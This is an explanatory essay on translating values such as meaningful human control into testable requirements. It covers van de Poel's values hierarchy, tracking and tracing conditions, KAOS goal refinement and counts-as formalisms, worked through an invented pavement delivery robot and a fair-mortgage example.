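# Encoding values for human oversight in goal models and argument notations: KAOS, i* and GSN

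## What is a values hierarchy, and what does human control require of a system?

Requirements engineering is the part of systems engineering that establishes, before a system is built, what it has to do. Requirements engineers often use a goal model, a diagram that breaks a broad goal into subgoals until each is concrete enough to assign to a single agent (a person, device or program). KAOS and i* (read "i star") are two notations for such models. KAOS focuses on breaking goals down and assigning them, while i* focuses on the people and systems involved and what each needs from the others.

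Safety engineers use a different kind of diagram language, called an argument notation. It links a claim, such as that a machine is acceptably safe to operate, to the reasoning and evidence behind it. Two common argument notations are GSN (Goal Structuring Notation) and CAE (Claims, Arguments, Evidence).

People who want an autonomous system to stay under human control want moral ideas in its specification. Someone should be answerable for what the system does, and it should stop when a person has good reason to stop it. An engineer cannot build "answerable" as it stands, nor can a tester test it, until somebody translates it into properties that can go on a checklist. Goal models and argument notations were not originally meant for writing down ethics. Whether they can express this translation depends on what form it takes and what human control requires.

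### From a value to a measurement in centimetres

In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy, a simple picture of how designers translate values into design requirements. The top level contains values, which are very general descriptions of what is good or worth respecting, such as privacy, safety or animal welfare. The middle level contains norms, which state what people ought to do or avoid in a given context because of a value. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough to guide a designer and, ideally, to be checked. In the handbook chapter *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) adds that designers may split any level into sublevels.

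One of his examples is a housing system for laying hens, described in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a blog post about one of his lectures. The value is animal welfare, and the norms include giving hens enough living space and laying nests. "Enough living space" then becomes at least 450 cm² of floor per hen (a sheet of A4 paper covers about 620 cm²) and a height of 40 cm over at least 65 per cent of the area. Anyone can check with a tape measure whether a cage complies, but the measurements don't show whether the hens are faring well.

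Van de Poel calls the downward movement specification. Each step adds content about the particular context, so it requires knowledge of hens and farms as well as ethics. An analyst can also work up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for. The 40 cm requirement is for the sake of living space, and living space is for the sake of animal welfare. This lets the analyst reconstruct the norms and values behind a design even if its makers never wrote them down. Van de Poel expects designers to go back and forth between the two directions.

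The figures at the bottom of the hierarchy can change while the values and norms above them stay the same. Since January 2012, European Union law has allowed cages for laying hens only in an "enriched" form, with nests, perches and at least 750 cm² per hen. That is two thirds more than the 450 cm² in van de Poel's example, for the same value and the same norm. His chapter lists a change in specification as one of five ways in which the values relevant to a technology change over time. An engineer who has kept only the bottom level of the hierarchy cannot tell whether 450 cm² still serves the value it was chosen for.

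Before specifying a value, designers need to say what it means, largely apart from any context of use, a step van de Poel calls conceptualisation. Some take informational privacy, for example, to be secrecy, and others take it to be control over who gets one's data and for what purpose. A third view, contextual integrity, holds that data should flow only in ways that fit the setting, so medical data may go to a doctor but not to an employer. Van de Poel derives a different design for a health app from each view, though privacy is at the top of the hierarchy in all three. Under secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. Under control, it needs a database of users' choices and an interface for revising them. Contextual integrity requires a prior study of the norms of data sharing and a way to regulate data streams accordingly.

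According to the institute's post, the usual drawing should have four levels rather than three, because it leaves out the choice of a conception. This criticism is fair, and it applies to the hen example too. The floor area makes sense if welfare means meeting the needs hens have in natural conditions. Somebody who thinks welfare depends on how the animals feel might measure stress instead, and could end up with quite different norms.

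A values hierarchy can help stakeholders locate their disagreements. Van de Poel suggested in the lecture that different stakeholders could each draw one and compare them to see whether they disagree about the meaning of a value, a norm, a requirement, or a trade-off between values. They may also agree on requirements while disagreeing about the values above them. One audience member asked whether people who care about hens should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel granted that this was an important moral question and that his approach, which starts once somebody has decided what to build, did not cover it.

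*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes requirements as both social and technical, so a rule about staffing can sit beside a rule about sensors. Some requirements are harder to check than a floor area. Van de Poel's *Design for values*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the chapter, includes a hierarchy for fuels that starts from sustainability as a value. It passes through justice between generations, justice within a generation and care for nature before reaching specific requirements. One is that the crop be inedible, which is easy to check. Another is that production should not worsen farmers' working conditions, which is harder to check. Van de Poel then asks whether meeting the requirements would count as an instance of respecting the value. Answering that takes judgement, because the steps between the levels are not deductions.

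### Tracking and tracing

The value most often at stake in debates about autonomous systems is meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the politics of autonomous weapons, where it stands for the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Its supporters fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine does serious harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that the principle had wide support but that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. They set out to supply one in the form of design requirements.

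Having a human "in the loop" is not enough for human control, because the human's job may consist of pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. Such a person affects the outcome but may lack the information or the options to affect the part that matters morally, or may have no idea what the machine can and cannot do.

For a better account of human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A phobia can defeat responsiveness, because an agoraphobic may see every reason to go out and help somebody in the street and still be unable to do it. Brainwashing defeats ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people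 act, and they adapt both conditions to fit.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. A system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the effects. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be some fact that matters morally, such as that there are children at a target. A method of finding out about P tracks it if two things hold:

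- If P were false, the method would not report P.
- If P were true, the method would report P.

The conditionals concern what would happen if things were different, so a good record is not enough to satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error. The wolves in the pictures mostly stood in snow, and the classifier was tracking the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

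A system must track, or respond to, both the relevant facts in its surroundings and the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if their reasons did. Whether it tracks also depends on what those people know. A fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that does not. The account allows for systems that work by probabilities, but its proponents admit that somebody must then set a reasonable threshold for reliability. They leave the choice of whose reasons to track, and which ones, to be settled case by case, and people disagree about it.

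Ownership becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers already used "tracing" for cases like that of the drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when she crashes, but whose responsibility traces back to her choice to drink. With autonomous systems the trail runs through several people. Pilots rely on collision avoidance systems that take over in a split second, and on the engineers, inspectors and mechanics behind them. If a pilot could not have known that the system would let him down, responsibility may trace back to somebody upstream. The condition is that among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system there is at least one who can do both of the following:

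- understand what the system is capable of and what effects its use may have in the world;
- understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of what the system does.

Tracing requires the same person to understand where the machine fails and to accept responsibility for its use. If the programmers know exactly where it fails but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and the commanders accept that responsibility without knowing where it fails, the condition is not met, even though all the required understanding exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing also requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, so it is not only a way to find a culprit afterwards.

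Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but a system that meets them may still do wrong. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war because she wants to carry out an unlawful attack. The weapon then tracks her reasons, and its behaviour traces to her. A designer who cares about the people around a machine therefore has to include their safety as a separate value, because human control does not guarantee it.

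How close are these conditions to something an engineer can use? Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, call them high-level design requirements, and then list what the conditions leave open. Who is the relevant human in a given situation? Must the system itself recognise whether that human understands it, or is that a matter for protocols? Their answer is a set of four properties:

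- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and the AI stays within it. In automated driving, an operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the automation is meant to work. The moral version adds where the system ought to operate to where it can. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it ought not to.
- Humans and AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context.
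- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and what people who are aware of their moral responsibility do.

The group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, developed these properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring. The properties are more specific than tracking and tracing, but in van de Poel's terms they still read as norms, since none of them contains a number or a test.

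In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) is concerned that attempts to apply the concept have been diverging. He reviews defence, automated driving and healthcare, derives common principles, and uses them to build a framework for any autonomous technology. The framework arranges people and subsystems by how close they are to the machine's operation. It draws on an earlier distinction between proximal reasons, such as those of a driver at the wheel, and distal reasons, such as the norms of a society. Calvert also describes a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, so some researchers have already tried to quantify the tracing condition.

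Calvert describes tracing as the presence of people who are able to exert control and who bear moral responsibility. This differs slightly from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who define it only in terms of understanding and add the ability to act in their commentary. The change helps engineers, because it is far easier to test whether someone can stop a machine than whether they understand it.

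### A hierarchy for autonomous weapons

Ilse Verdiesen, a major in the Royal Netherlands Army, has drawn a values hierarchy for human oversight. In an essay on keeping control of autonomous weapons, she imagines an armed drone escorting a food convoy to a refugee camp near the Syrian border. The drone's software detects a car approaching at speed, with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four. She suggests that soldiers in the convoy would probably see the attack as protecting their security, while local residents might say that the passengers were just driving by, and aid organisations would call for an account of what happened. She picks accountability from the values at stake for her hierarchy.

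Under it she places two norms, transparency of decision-making and insight into the algorithm. Transparency leads to requirements that the weapon display its decision tree, the variables it used (such as the expected collateral damage of different attacks) and its sensor information (such as images of the site). Insight leads to requirements for a screen that shows the algorithm in readable form and a download function for any changes the algorithm has made through machine learning, so that an independent party such as a United Nations tribunal could study them.

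All of these requirements serve to explain an attack, but none gives anyone the means to prevent one. This follows from Verdiesen's choice of accountability as the value and from how she defines it. Her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Verdiesen does not rely on control because, she argues, no human action can intervene once someone has launched an autonomous weapon. She therefore turns to a broader notion of human oversight that includes institutions.

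The thesis distinguishes three accountability gaps, which are useful for checking the hierarchy. A technical gap exists if nobody can retrieve information about what the machine did. A socio-technical gap exists if the information is available but operators lack the skill or motivation to interpret it, and a governance gap exists if no institution presses them to account for it. Verdiesen's requirements address the technical gap well but do little for the other two, because displaying decision variables and providing a download function neither trains operators nor creates an institution to hold them to account. She uses the diagram for orientation and does not apply it strictly as a method for specifying and testing requirements.

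### An invented example: the delivery robot

A smaller, invented case makes the notations easier to compare. A company runs self-driving wheeled robots that carry parcels along pavements. A supervisor in an office watches several of them by video and can order any of them to stop.

The hierarchy contains two values, the safety of passers-by and accountability, and two norms. The tracking norm is that the robot yields when the supervisor has moral reason to stop it. For example, if a man has collapsed on the pavement and the people kneeling around him have left a gap just wide enough for the robot, driving through would break no rule about clearance, but the supervisor would have every reason to stop it. The tracing norm is that someone who understands the robot's limits, and accepts being answerable for what it does, is able to stop it. Five requirements follow.

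| Design requirement | Kind | Norm it serves |
|---|---|---|
| An alert reaches the supervisor within 2 seconds of a hazard arising | Technical | Tracking |
| The supervisor decides within 6 seconds of the alert | Social | Tracking |
| The robot halts within 2 seconds of the supervisor's order | Technical | Tracking and tracing |
| Every supervisor has had training in the robot's limits and in what supervisors answer for | Social | Tracing, and tracking too |
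| No supervisor watches more than a fixed number of robots | Social | Tracking and tracing |

Asking "for the sake of what?" from the bottom up shows that the hierarchy is not a tree, because one requirement can serve two higher ones. The cap on robots is there to give the supervisor the attention to decide in 6 seconds, which serves tracking, and to make her power to stop a robot more than nominal, which serves tracing. Training also serves both because, as with the fuel gauge, what a robot's signals mean to somebody depends on whether they know its quirks.

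The norms are narrower than the conditions they come from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, legislators or others along the chain, but the robot's norm covers only the supervisor's. The tracing norm includes the ability to stop the robot, as Calvert's reading does. The example also omits the records and forum that Bovens's definition of accountability would require, so a company drawing up a full hierarchy would have to add them.

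The three time limits add up to 10 seconds. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the robot could travel up to 14 metres before it halts. That may be good enough for a crowd around a sick man some way ahead, if the alert comes early. It is too slow for a child who steps out from a doorway, so in that case the robot must brake without waiting for anyone to decide.

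## Is the step from value to norm to requirement a matter of logic?

Van de Poel says the relation between the layers of any values hierarchy is not deductive, so a designer cannot logically derive the lower elements from the higher ones. The delivery robot's 2-second alert, for example, does not follow from "safety" alone. Whoever set the limit had to know how fast the robot moves and how crowded pavements get, and then decide how much delay was tolerable.

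### What each step adds

Part of the reason is that each step down requires knowledge of context. If a technical installation is liable to explode, its designers may specify safety as making an explosion as improbable as possible. If another installation is very unlikely to explode but could leak something toxic, its designers need a norm about leaks. Neither norm would be adequate for the other installation.

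The rest of the reason would remain even if designers knew all the facts. Several specifications of the same value may be defensible, and choosing among them requires a value judgement, which van de Poel calls latitude or discretion. He offers criteria for a good step, but he expects them to rule out bad specifications rather than identify a single correct one.

The step from value to norm goes from what is good to what people should do about it. In his lecture slides, van de Poel defines a value as a property that corresponds to a reason for responding positively to the thing that has it. A car's safety gives people such a reason, but its red colour probably does not. The reason is only pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. Responding positively can mean admiring, protecting, respecting or maximising, among other things. The right response to a beautiful sunset is to enjoy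 it, and it would be odd to try to improve it, but an architect has to create a building's beauty before anyone can admire it.

Van de Poel therefore asks whether a norm is an appropriate response to the value, and whether the norms taken together are a sufficient one. The sufficiency test is meant to stop designers from picking one convenient response and ignoring the rest. For hens, the norms that people drew from ethology, the study of animals' natural behaviour, include space, nests, perches, and litter for scratching and dust-bathing. The European rules of 1988, which contain the figure of 450 cm², covered only space, so a farmer could meet every figure in them and still fall well short of a sufficient response to animal welfare. Conventional battery cages could not satisfy the other three norms, and regulators thought it economically undesirable to write requirements that would in effect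 forbid the most common cage.

To turn a norm into a requirement, the designer narrows the norm's scope, its end or the means to it. Van de Poel's example is the norm "maximise the operational safety of a chemical plant". It might become a requirement to minimise the probability of fatal accidents (a narrower end), when staff operate the plant appropriately (a narrower scope), by adding redundant safety valves (a particular means). The requirement is adequate if every design that counts as meeting it also counts as meeting the norm. A requirement that covers only fatal accidents may still be adequate if statistics show that fatal and non-fatal accidents rise and fall together in this type of plant.

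The robot's requirements narrow the tracking norm in the same way. The supervisor has 6 seconds to decide after an alert, so the requirement applies only to situations that trigger one. If the robot's software detects a wide enough gap among the people kneeling around the sick man, there may be no alert.

### Entailment runs the other way

Formal goal models have a stricter standard. In KAOS, a refinement is correct only if, among other conditions, the subgoals and the facts about the domain together imply the parent goal:

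G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G

Here G₁ to Gₙ are the subgoals, Dom is the set of domain facts and G is the parent. The symbol ⊨ means that G is true in every situation where everything to its left is true. For example, if the robot never exceeds walking pace and the supervisor responds to an alert by ordering a stop, the three time limits imply that the robot travels no more than 14 metres after the hazard arises.

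Van de Poel's view is compatible with goal modelling because the two make claims about opposite directions. He denies that a designer can deduce requirements by working down from the value. A goal model requires only that the subgoals imply the parent goal above them. Quite different sets of subgoals might do so, and the model allows the designer to choose among them. Van de Poel's test of adequacy also runs upward and has much the same form as an entailment, since whatever meets the requirement must meet the norm.

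The difficulty lies in the words "counts as meeting". Arithmetic can show whether three time limits keep the robot within 14 metres. But under the tracking norm, the robot yields when the supervisor has *moral reason* to stop it. The time limits and the robot's top speed have nothing to do with moral reasons, so the norm does not follow from them without at least one premise that links them to such reasons.

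New information also affects entailment and specification differently. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when others are added, but a single new fact can make a specification fail. "Halting within 10 seconds respects the safety of passers-by" may seem acceptable until somebody points out that a child could step out of a doorway.

Requirements engineers still have good reasons to want precision. *Desiree* (Li, 2016), a doctoral thesis that proposes a formal calculus for refining requirements, lists vagueness, ambiguity and inconsistency among the "afflictions" of what stakeholders ask for. That is the right way to treat vagueness in a time limit. But a norm such as "enough living space" is vague partly because people have yet to decide what counts as enough, and an engineer who replaces it with a number has made that decision for them.

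### X counts as Y in context C

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a formal link between values, norms and requirements that allows for context. In an interpretation stage, people translate values into norms, and norms into requirements that concern only the system's inputs and outputs. In an observation stage, they check the inputs and outputs against those requirements by formal verification, simulation or monitoring. The requirements form a "glass box" around an AI system whose inner workings may be opaque, so the method applies to neural networks as well as lists of rules.

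The counts-as relation, "X counts as Y in context C", links abstract concepts to concrete ones. The philosopher John Searle used this wording to explain how social institutions work, such as how a piece of printed paper can be money. The Glass-Box approach treats the relation as contextual subsumption, which means that within context C, everything that falls under the concept X also falls under the concept Y. Outside C, the statement has no force. Logicians have formalised the relation in modal logic, which deals with necessity and possibility, and in description logic, which deals with classes of things and how they relate, so software can apply it.

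Within a context, then, people can make deductions from a counts-as statement just as they can from a goal model. The approach also makes the context part of the statement, and people adopt the statement after discussion instead of claiming to have derived it. In the paper's simple example, revealing only the personal information that the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy from a bank customer's point of view. The matching requirement is that only such information enters the system.

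Aler Tubella and colleagues use van de Poel's "for the sake of" for the upward direction, and present the two links as two directions of one relation. But treating them as mirror images would be a mistake.

The company trains its supervisors for the sake of accountability, but training them doesn't count as being accountable. For Van de Poel, one thing can be for the sake of another if it is a means to it, is part of it, makes it possible, or removes an obstacle to it. Only some of these relations would support a counts-as statement.

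He adds that justification can run both ways, which is awkward for any proof. Farmers give hens space for the sake of animal welfare and never the reverse, yet it makes sense to say that animal welfare is a value partly *because* hens should have enough space. He made a similar point about values at the lecture that the Delft Design for Values Institute reported. Asked how to defend a value such as privacy, he answered that one has to refer to other values until one reaches a fundamental value or ends up with a network of values that justify each other. In a logical proof, such mutual justification would be circular.

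Aler Tubella and colleagues do not offer a logic for "for the sake of", and they leave a formalism for the full hierarchy to future work. They are also inconsistent about how much the box proves. In the abstract they write of a guarantee that the system adheres to the value, but in the body they claim only that people may say it does in a specific context, and their method supports only this weaker claim.

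Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022), in *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, take the formalisation further. They object that analysts must repeat the Glass-Box interpretation for each application, which takes expertise and may give varying results. They also object that Glass-Box's focus on measurable requirements limits it to technical compliance. Their framework stores norms in a reusable graph, written in description logic with explicit contexts. Each norm connects a value, a stakeholder's concern and a feature of the technology, such as the use of personal data. People can assess norms by questionnaire as well as by automatic test.

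The graph starts from a definition of ethical AI as AI that does not violate AI ethics. This is convenient for a checklist, but van de Poel describes many ways to respond to a value, and the definition includes only one of them, not violating it.

### Three readings of a fair mortgage

The main example in the Glass-Box paper is a system that decides on mortgage applications and ought to be fair. Aler Tubella and colleagues find at least three readings of "fair":

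- Between bank and customer, the bank should not run a high risk of losing its money, and a customer who can afford a mortgage should get one. One possible norm is to lend if the loan is below 70 per cent of what the property would fetch in a forced sale. Another is to lend if the monthly payments are below 30 per cent of the customer's expected income.
- Between customers, similar people should get the same decision. The norm might apply to customers in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000.
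- Over time, the bank should not change its policy drastically without warning.

They claim only that their method ties each norm openly to a reading, not that these are the best norms. The openness is useful because bias can enter through the definition of "similar". If the bank compares expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs. As with the health app, the requirements depend on the conception of the value. People often overlook this dependence, according to Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, but here the method makes it explicit.

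The readings can still conflict after they are written down. Suppose two applicants of the same age want the same loan, with payments of $900 a month. One earns $3,050 a month, so the payments would take 29.5 per cent of her income and the bank should lend. The other earns $2,950, so they would take 30.5 per cent of his. The income norm doesn't entitle him to the loan, but he is similar enough to the first applicant that he should get the same decision. The bank can approve both, because the income norm forbids only certain refusals. But then somebody earning $2,850 can claim the same treatment as the second applicant, and so on down the income scale, as long as there are applicants to fill the gaps. The income threshold then no longer has any effect, although both norms are reasonable. Software could detect this conflict, which is a good argument for formal norms, but someone would still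 have to decide which norm takes priority.

Privacy raises a different problem. A couple who qualify for a loan are expecting a child and plan to work part-time afterwards, which could cut their income to 75 per cent of its present level. The rule about tax information is a compromise on whether they should have to tell the bank. It gives the bank a good deal of information about their finances but none about the baby. Aler Tubella and colleagues say explicitly that the rule exists to balance two values. The counts-as statement, however, records only that this much disclosure counts as respecting privacy, so a later reader would not know that privacy had been limited to accommodate another value.

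### Can a moral judgement go among the facts?

A simple way to restore entailment is to add the missing premise to the domain facts: "a design that meets requirements R₁ to Rₙ respects value V in context C". The requirements and the domain facts then together imply that the design respects V. The proof is valid, and a goal model can represent it without any extension.

But this works for any specification. If we add "a cage with 450 cm² of floor per hen respects animal welfare" to the facts, we can prove that the battery cage of 1988 respects animal welfare. The 450 cm² figure was partly a concession to the economics of egg production, but it now looks like a fact about hens.

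This matters in practice because engineers check domain facts by observation and ask whoever knows the domain to approve them. A network engineer can measure how long an order takes to reach the robot, but she can't measure whether 10 seconds is soon enough to respect the people on the pavement, and she has no special authority to decide it. If both statements are on her list, she will probably approve both. Later reviewers will have little reason to reopen the second, since no measurement will contradict it.

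Disagreement is also hard to represent in a single list of facts. If the bank holds that a lending rule respects fairness and its customers hold that it does not, the list contains a contradiction, from which classical logic allows any conclusion. The modeller then has to delete one side's view. Counts-as avoids this by giving each party its own context. But statements in separate contexts do not contradict each other, so the model loses part of what a customer means by calling the rule unfair, which is that the bank is wrong.

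A defender of formal models can reply that the objection is to how premises are classified, not to logic. The modeller can give every premise a type, such as measurement, assumption about people or value judgement, and send each type to different reviewers. The proof stays the same, but anyone can now list the value judgements it depends on. The modeller also has to state the moral premise, because the proof fails without it. In an informal document, the same premise could easily go unstated.

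I think this reply succeeds against the charge that entailment and moral judgement cannot mix.

Assigning types to premises leaves two difficulties. First, some premises are hard to classify. "The supervisor has adequate training" partly reports on a course and partly judges it, and "hazard" already involves a view about what deserves an alert. Second, a reviewer can see from the type what sort of statement she is reading, but not why anyone believed it.

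### Five tests for a notation

The argument so far suggests five questions to ask about KAOS, i*, GSN or any other notation meant to turn values into requirements.

1. Can a reader tell values, norms and requirements apart? If all three appear as boxes labelled "goal", the reader cannot see where the modeller went from what is good to what people should do, or from there to a number.

2. Is there a place to record why a step is justified? GSN has a justification element for such reasons. A bare counts-as statement has none, which is how the compromise behind the tax-information rule drops out of sight.

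3. Is there a place to record the context in which the step holds? One of the Glass-Box paper's possible rules caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. The rule may work well in ordinary times, but if the central rate falls to zero, the bank has to lend for nothing. Someone who knows which conditions the rule was written for can tell when to revise it.

4. Can the modeller show a conflict between values without ranking them? Van de Poel's slides contain a scoring table in which privacy has a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2. A design that scores 5 and 1 beats one that scores 2 and 5, by 17 points to 16. With equal weights the other design wins, so the weights decide the matter and somebody has to defend them. He also points out that often only the specifications conflict. Privacy as secrecy may clash with explainability where privacy as informed consent does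 not, although respecifying can also become an excuse for relaxing a value too far. A modeller who can mark the conflict at the right layer keeps both possibilities in view.

5. Can a reader find out who holds each value and who answers for each norm? Stakeholders may disagree at any layer of a hierarchy and even, as van de Poel notes, about whether a value is relevant at all. Nobody can trace such a disagreement in a diagram without names. Brännström and colleagues connect each norm to a stakeholder's concern, which goes some way towards this. But the person whom a norm protects is seldom the person who has to answer when somebody breaks it, and for the robot's tracing norm the company would need to name both.

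## How does KAOS break a control norm down into requirements and assign them?

In *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation* (1991), Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde included goals, agents and the agents' responsibilities in the requirements model, which final specifications usually leave out. Their case study was a simple elevator. Axel van Lamsweerde and his group at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium developed the approach into KAOS, which stands for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". In a 2004 keynote, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde reported that a university spin-off had used KAOS in about 20 industrial projects. The models he gave figures for had between 56 and 640 goals.

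Most of those projects involved no formal analysis. Modellers can draw diagrams, define each goal in ordinary language, and write formulas only for the parts that warrant them. The robot's tracking norm warrants one because a formula brings out premises that are easy to miss in a diagram.

### Goals, facts and agents

A KAOS goal prescribes something that a system should achieve, and the system includes the people and devices around the software. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde gives the example that train doors should be closed while the train is moving. A domain property is a description, such as that a train is moving if and only if its speed is not zero. People can negotiate a prescription or replace it with another, but they cannot negotiate a description. In *Software Requirements Engineering*, Cailliau (2018) also allows domain hypotheses,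 which are descriptions that the analyst assumes but that may turn out to be false.

Most goals need several agents to cooperate. The modeller finds subgoals by asking *how* the system can meet a goal, and parent goals by asking *why* it has that goal. In an AND-refinement, meeting all the subgoals meets the parent. An OR-refinement gives alternative sets of subgoals, any one of which is enough to meet the parent. Refinement stops when the modeller can assign each remaining goal to a single agent.

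If the agent responsible for a goal is part of the software being built, the goal is a requirement. If the agent is a person or a device outside the software, the goal is an expectation. Software cannot enforce an expectation. In his 2001 tutorial *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde writes that expectations will "hopefully" hold thanks to organisational norms, regulations or physical laws. KAOS therefore uses "requirement" more narrowly than van de Poel does. For example, the supervisor's 6 seconds to decide is a design requirement in the values hierarchy but an expectation in KAOS.

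Goals with a clear-cut test of satisfaction come in three main types:

- **Achieve**, C ⇒ ◊T: whenever C holds, T holds sooner or later. With a deadline d, the formula is C ⇒ ◊≤d T.
- **Maintain**, C ⇒ G: whenever C holds, the good condition G holds too.
- **Avoid**, C ⇒ ¬B: whenever C holds, the bad condition B does not.

The double arrow means the implication holds in every state the system passes through, not just at the start. A history is a sequence of these states, and a goal defines the set of histories that conform to it. The system meets the goal only if *all* its possible histories belong to that set. This suits the tracking condition, because a robot that has stopped every time so far may still have a possible history in which it drives on.

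### When is a refinement correct?

The entailment from the subgoals and domain properties to the parent goal is only the first of three conditions for a correct refinement.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G | The subgoals and the domain properties together imply the parent |
| Consistency | {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊭ false | The subgoals do not contradict one another or the domain |
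| Minimality | {all Gⱼ except Gᵢ, Dom} ⊭ G, for each i | Without any one of the subgoals, the rest no longer imply the parent |

Without the consistency condition, contradictory subgoals would pass the completeness test for any parent. Cailliau treats minimality as an ideal.

One of van Lamsweerde's train examples shows how easily a gap in a refinement can go unnoticed. The parent goal is that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next. An obvious refinement has two subgoals: the next block's signal eventually turns to "go", and a train whose signal is at "go" moves on. These are not sufficient, because a program that searches for counterexamples found a history in which the train rolls back to the previous block before the signal changes. The missing subgoal is that the train waits where it is until it can move on. Such a search covers only histories up to a fixed length,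 so it can find gaps but cannot prove that a refinement has none.

Modellers can avoid most of this work by using refinement patterns already proved correct. The milestone pattern splits "P leads to Q" into "P leads to R" and "R leads to Q". Cailliau applies it to a pool of spent nuclear fuel, which must receive cold water within 55 hours of a loss of cooling. Operators must request the water within 5 hours, and it must arrive within 50 hours of the request.

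### The robot's ten seconds

The tracking norm has the same shape. Let *Reason* mean that the supervisor has moral reason to stop a particular robot, and *Halted* that the robot is standing still. The norm becomes an Achieve goal with a deadline:

Reason ⇒ ◊≤10s Halted

The three time limits give three subgoals:

- Alert goal: Hazard ⇒ ◊≤2s Alert
- Decision goal: Alert ∧ Reason ⇒ ◊≤6s Order
- Halting goal: Order ⇒ ◊≤2s Halted

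*Alert* means that an alert has reached the supervisor, and *Order* that she has ordered a stop. Because the decision goal includes *Reason*, she may look at the video and let the robot go on. The milestone pattern would suggest a simpler goal, Alert ⇒ ◊≤6s Order, but that would require her to stop the robot at every alert, whatever she saw on the screen, like the operator who presses a button by reflex.

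Because the supervisor has discretion, the refinement is no longer complete. In one counterexample, the software detects a wide enough gap beside the sick man on the pavement, so no alert is sent and the robot drives through, although the supervisor has moral reason to stop it. In another, a man stumbles in front of the robot but gets up before the alert arrives. The supervisor no longer has reason to order a stop, but the norm as written still requires a halt within 10 seconds of the stumble.

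Two further premises close these gaps:

- Coverage: Reason ⇒ Hazard
- Persistence: Reason ⇒ Reason W Halted

The symbol W stands for "unless", so persistence means that the reason lasts unless the robot halts. Suppose the supervisor has moral reason to stop the robot at some moment. By coverage there is a hazard, so an alert reaches her within 2 seconds. Either the robot has already halted by then or, by persistence, she still has the reason. If she does, she orders a stop within 6 seconds and the robot halts within 2 more, so it halts within 10 seconds in total. The refinement is consistent, because a history in which everything happens on time satisfies all the subgoals and premises. It is also minimal. Without the alert goal, for example, the supervisor might never learn of the hazard.

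The persistence premise does little harm, and the modeller could even drop it and weaken the norm to cover only reasons that last until the robot halts. The coverage premise is a bigger problem. If "hazard" means what the software is built to detect, the premise is false, as the sick man shows. If it means any situation that gives the supervisor moral reason to stop the robot, the premise is true by definition, but then the alert goal requires the software to recognise moral reasons. The company could instead expect the supervisor to notice such cases on video, without an alert, and order a stop within 8 seconds, but that is a lot to expect of somebody watching several robots.

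### Which agent can realise which goal?

A correct refinement may still include goals that nobody can carry out. For Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, an agent has a set of variables it can monitor and a set it can control, and no two agents control the same variable. To realise a goal, an agent has to monitor what the goal refers to and control what the goal constrains. Formally, there must be some way for the agent to choose its next actions from what it has monitored and done so far, such that

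RUN(agent) = HIST(G)

RUN(agent) is the set of histories that can occur when the agent acts in this way, and HIST(G) is the set of histories that conform to the goal.

Letier and van Lamsweerde explain the equals sign with the example of a pump that drains a mine. The goal is that the pump is on when the water is high. A controller that cannot monitor the water could meet this goal by always leaving the pump on, but that is more restrictive than the goal requires, so the controller does not count as able to realise it. By the same reasoning, a robot that never left the depot would always be halted when the supervisor had moral reason to stop it, but this would not count as tracking.

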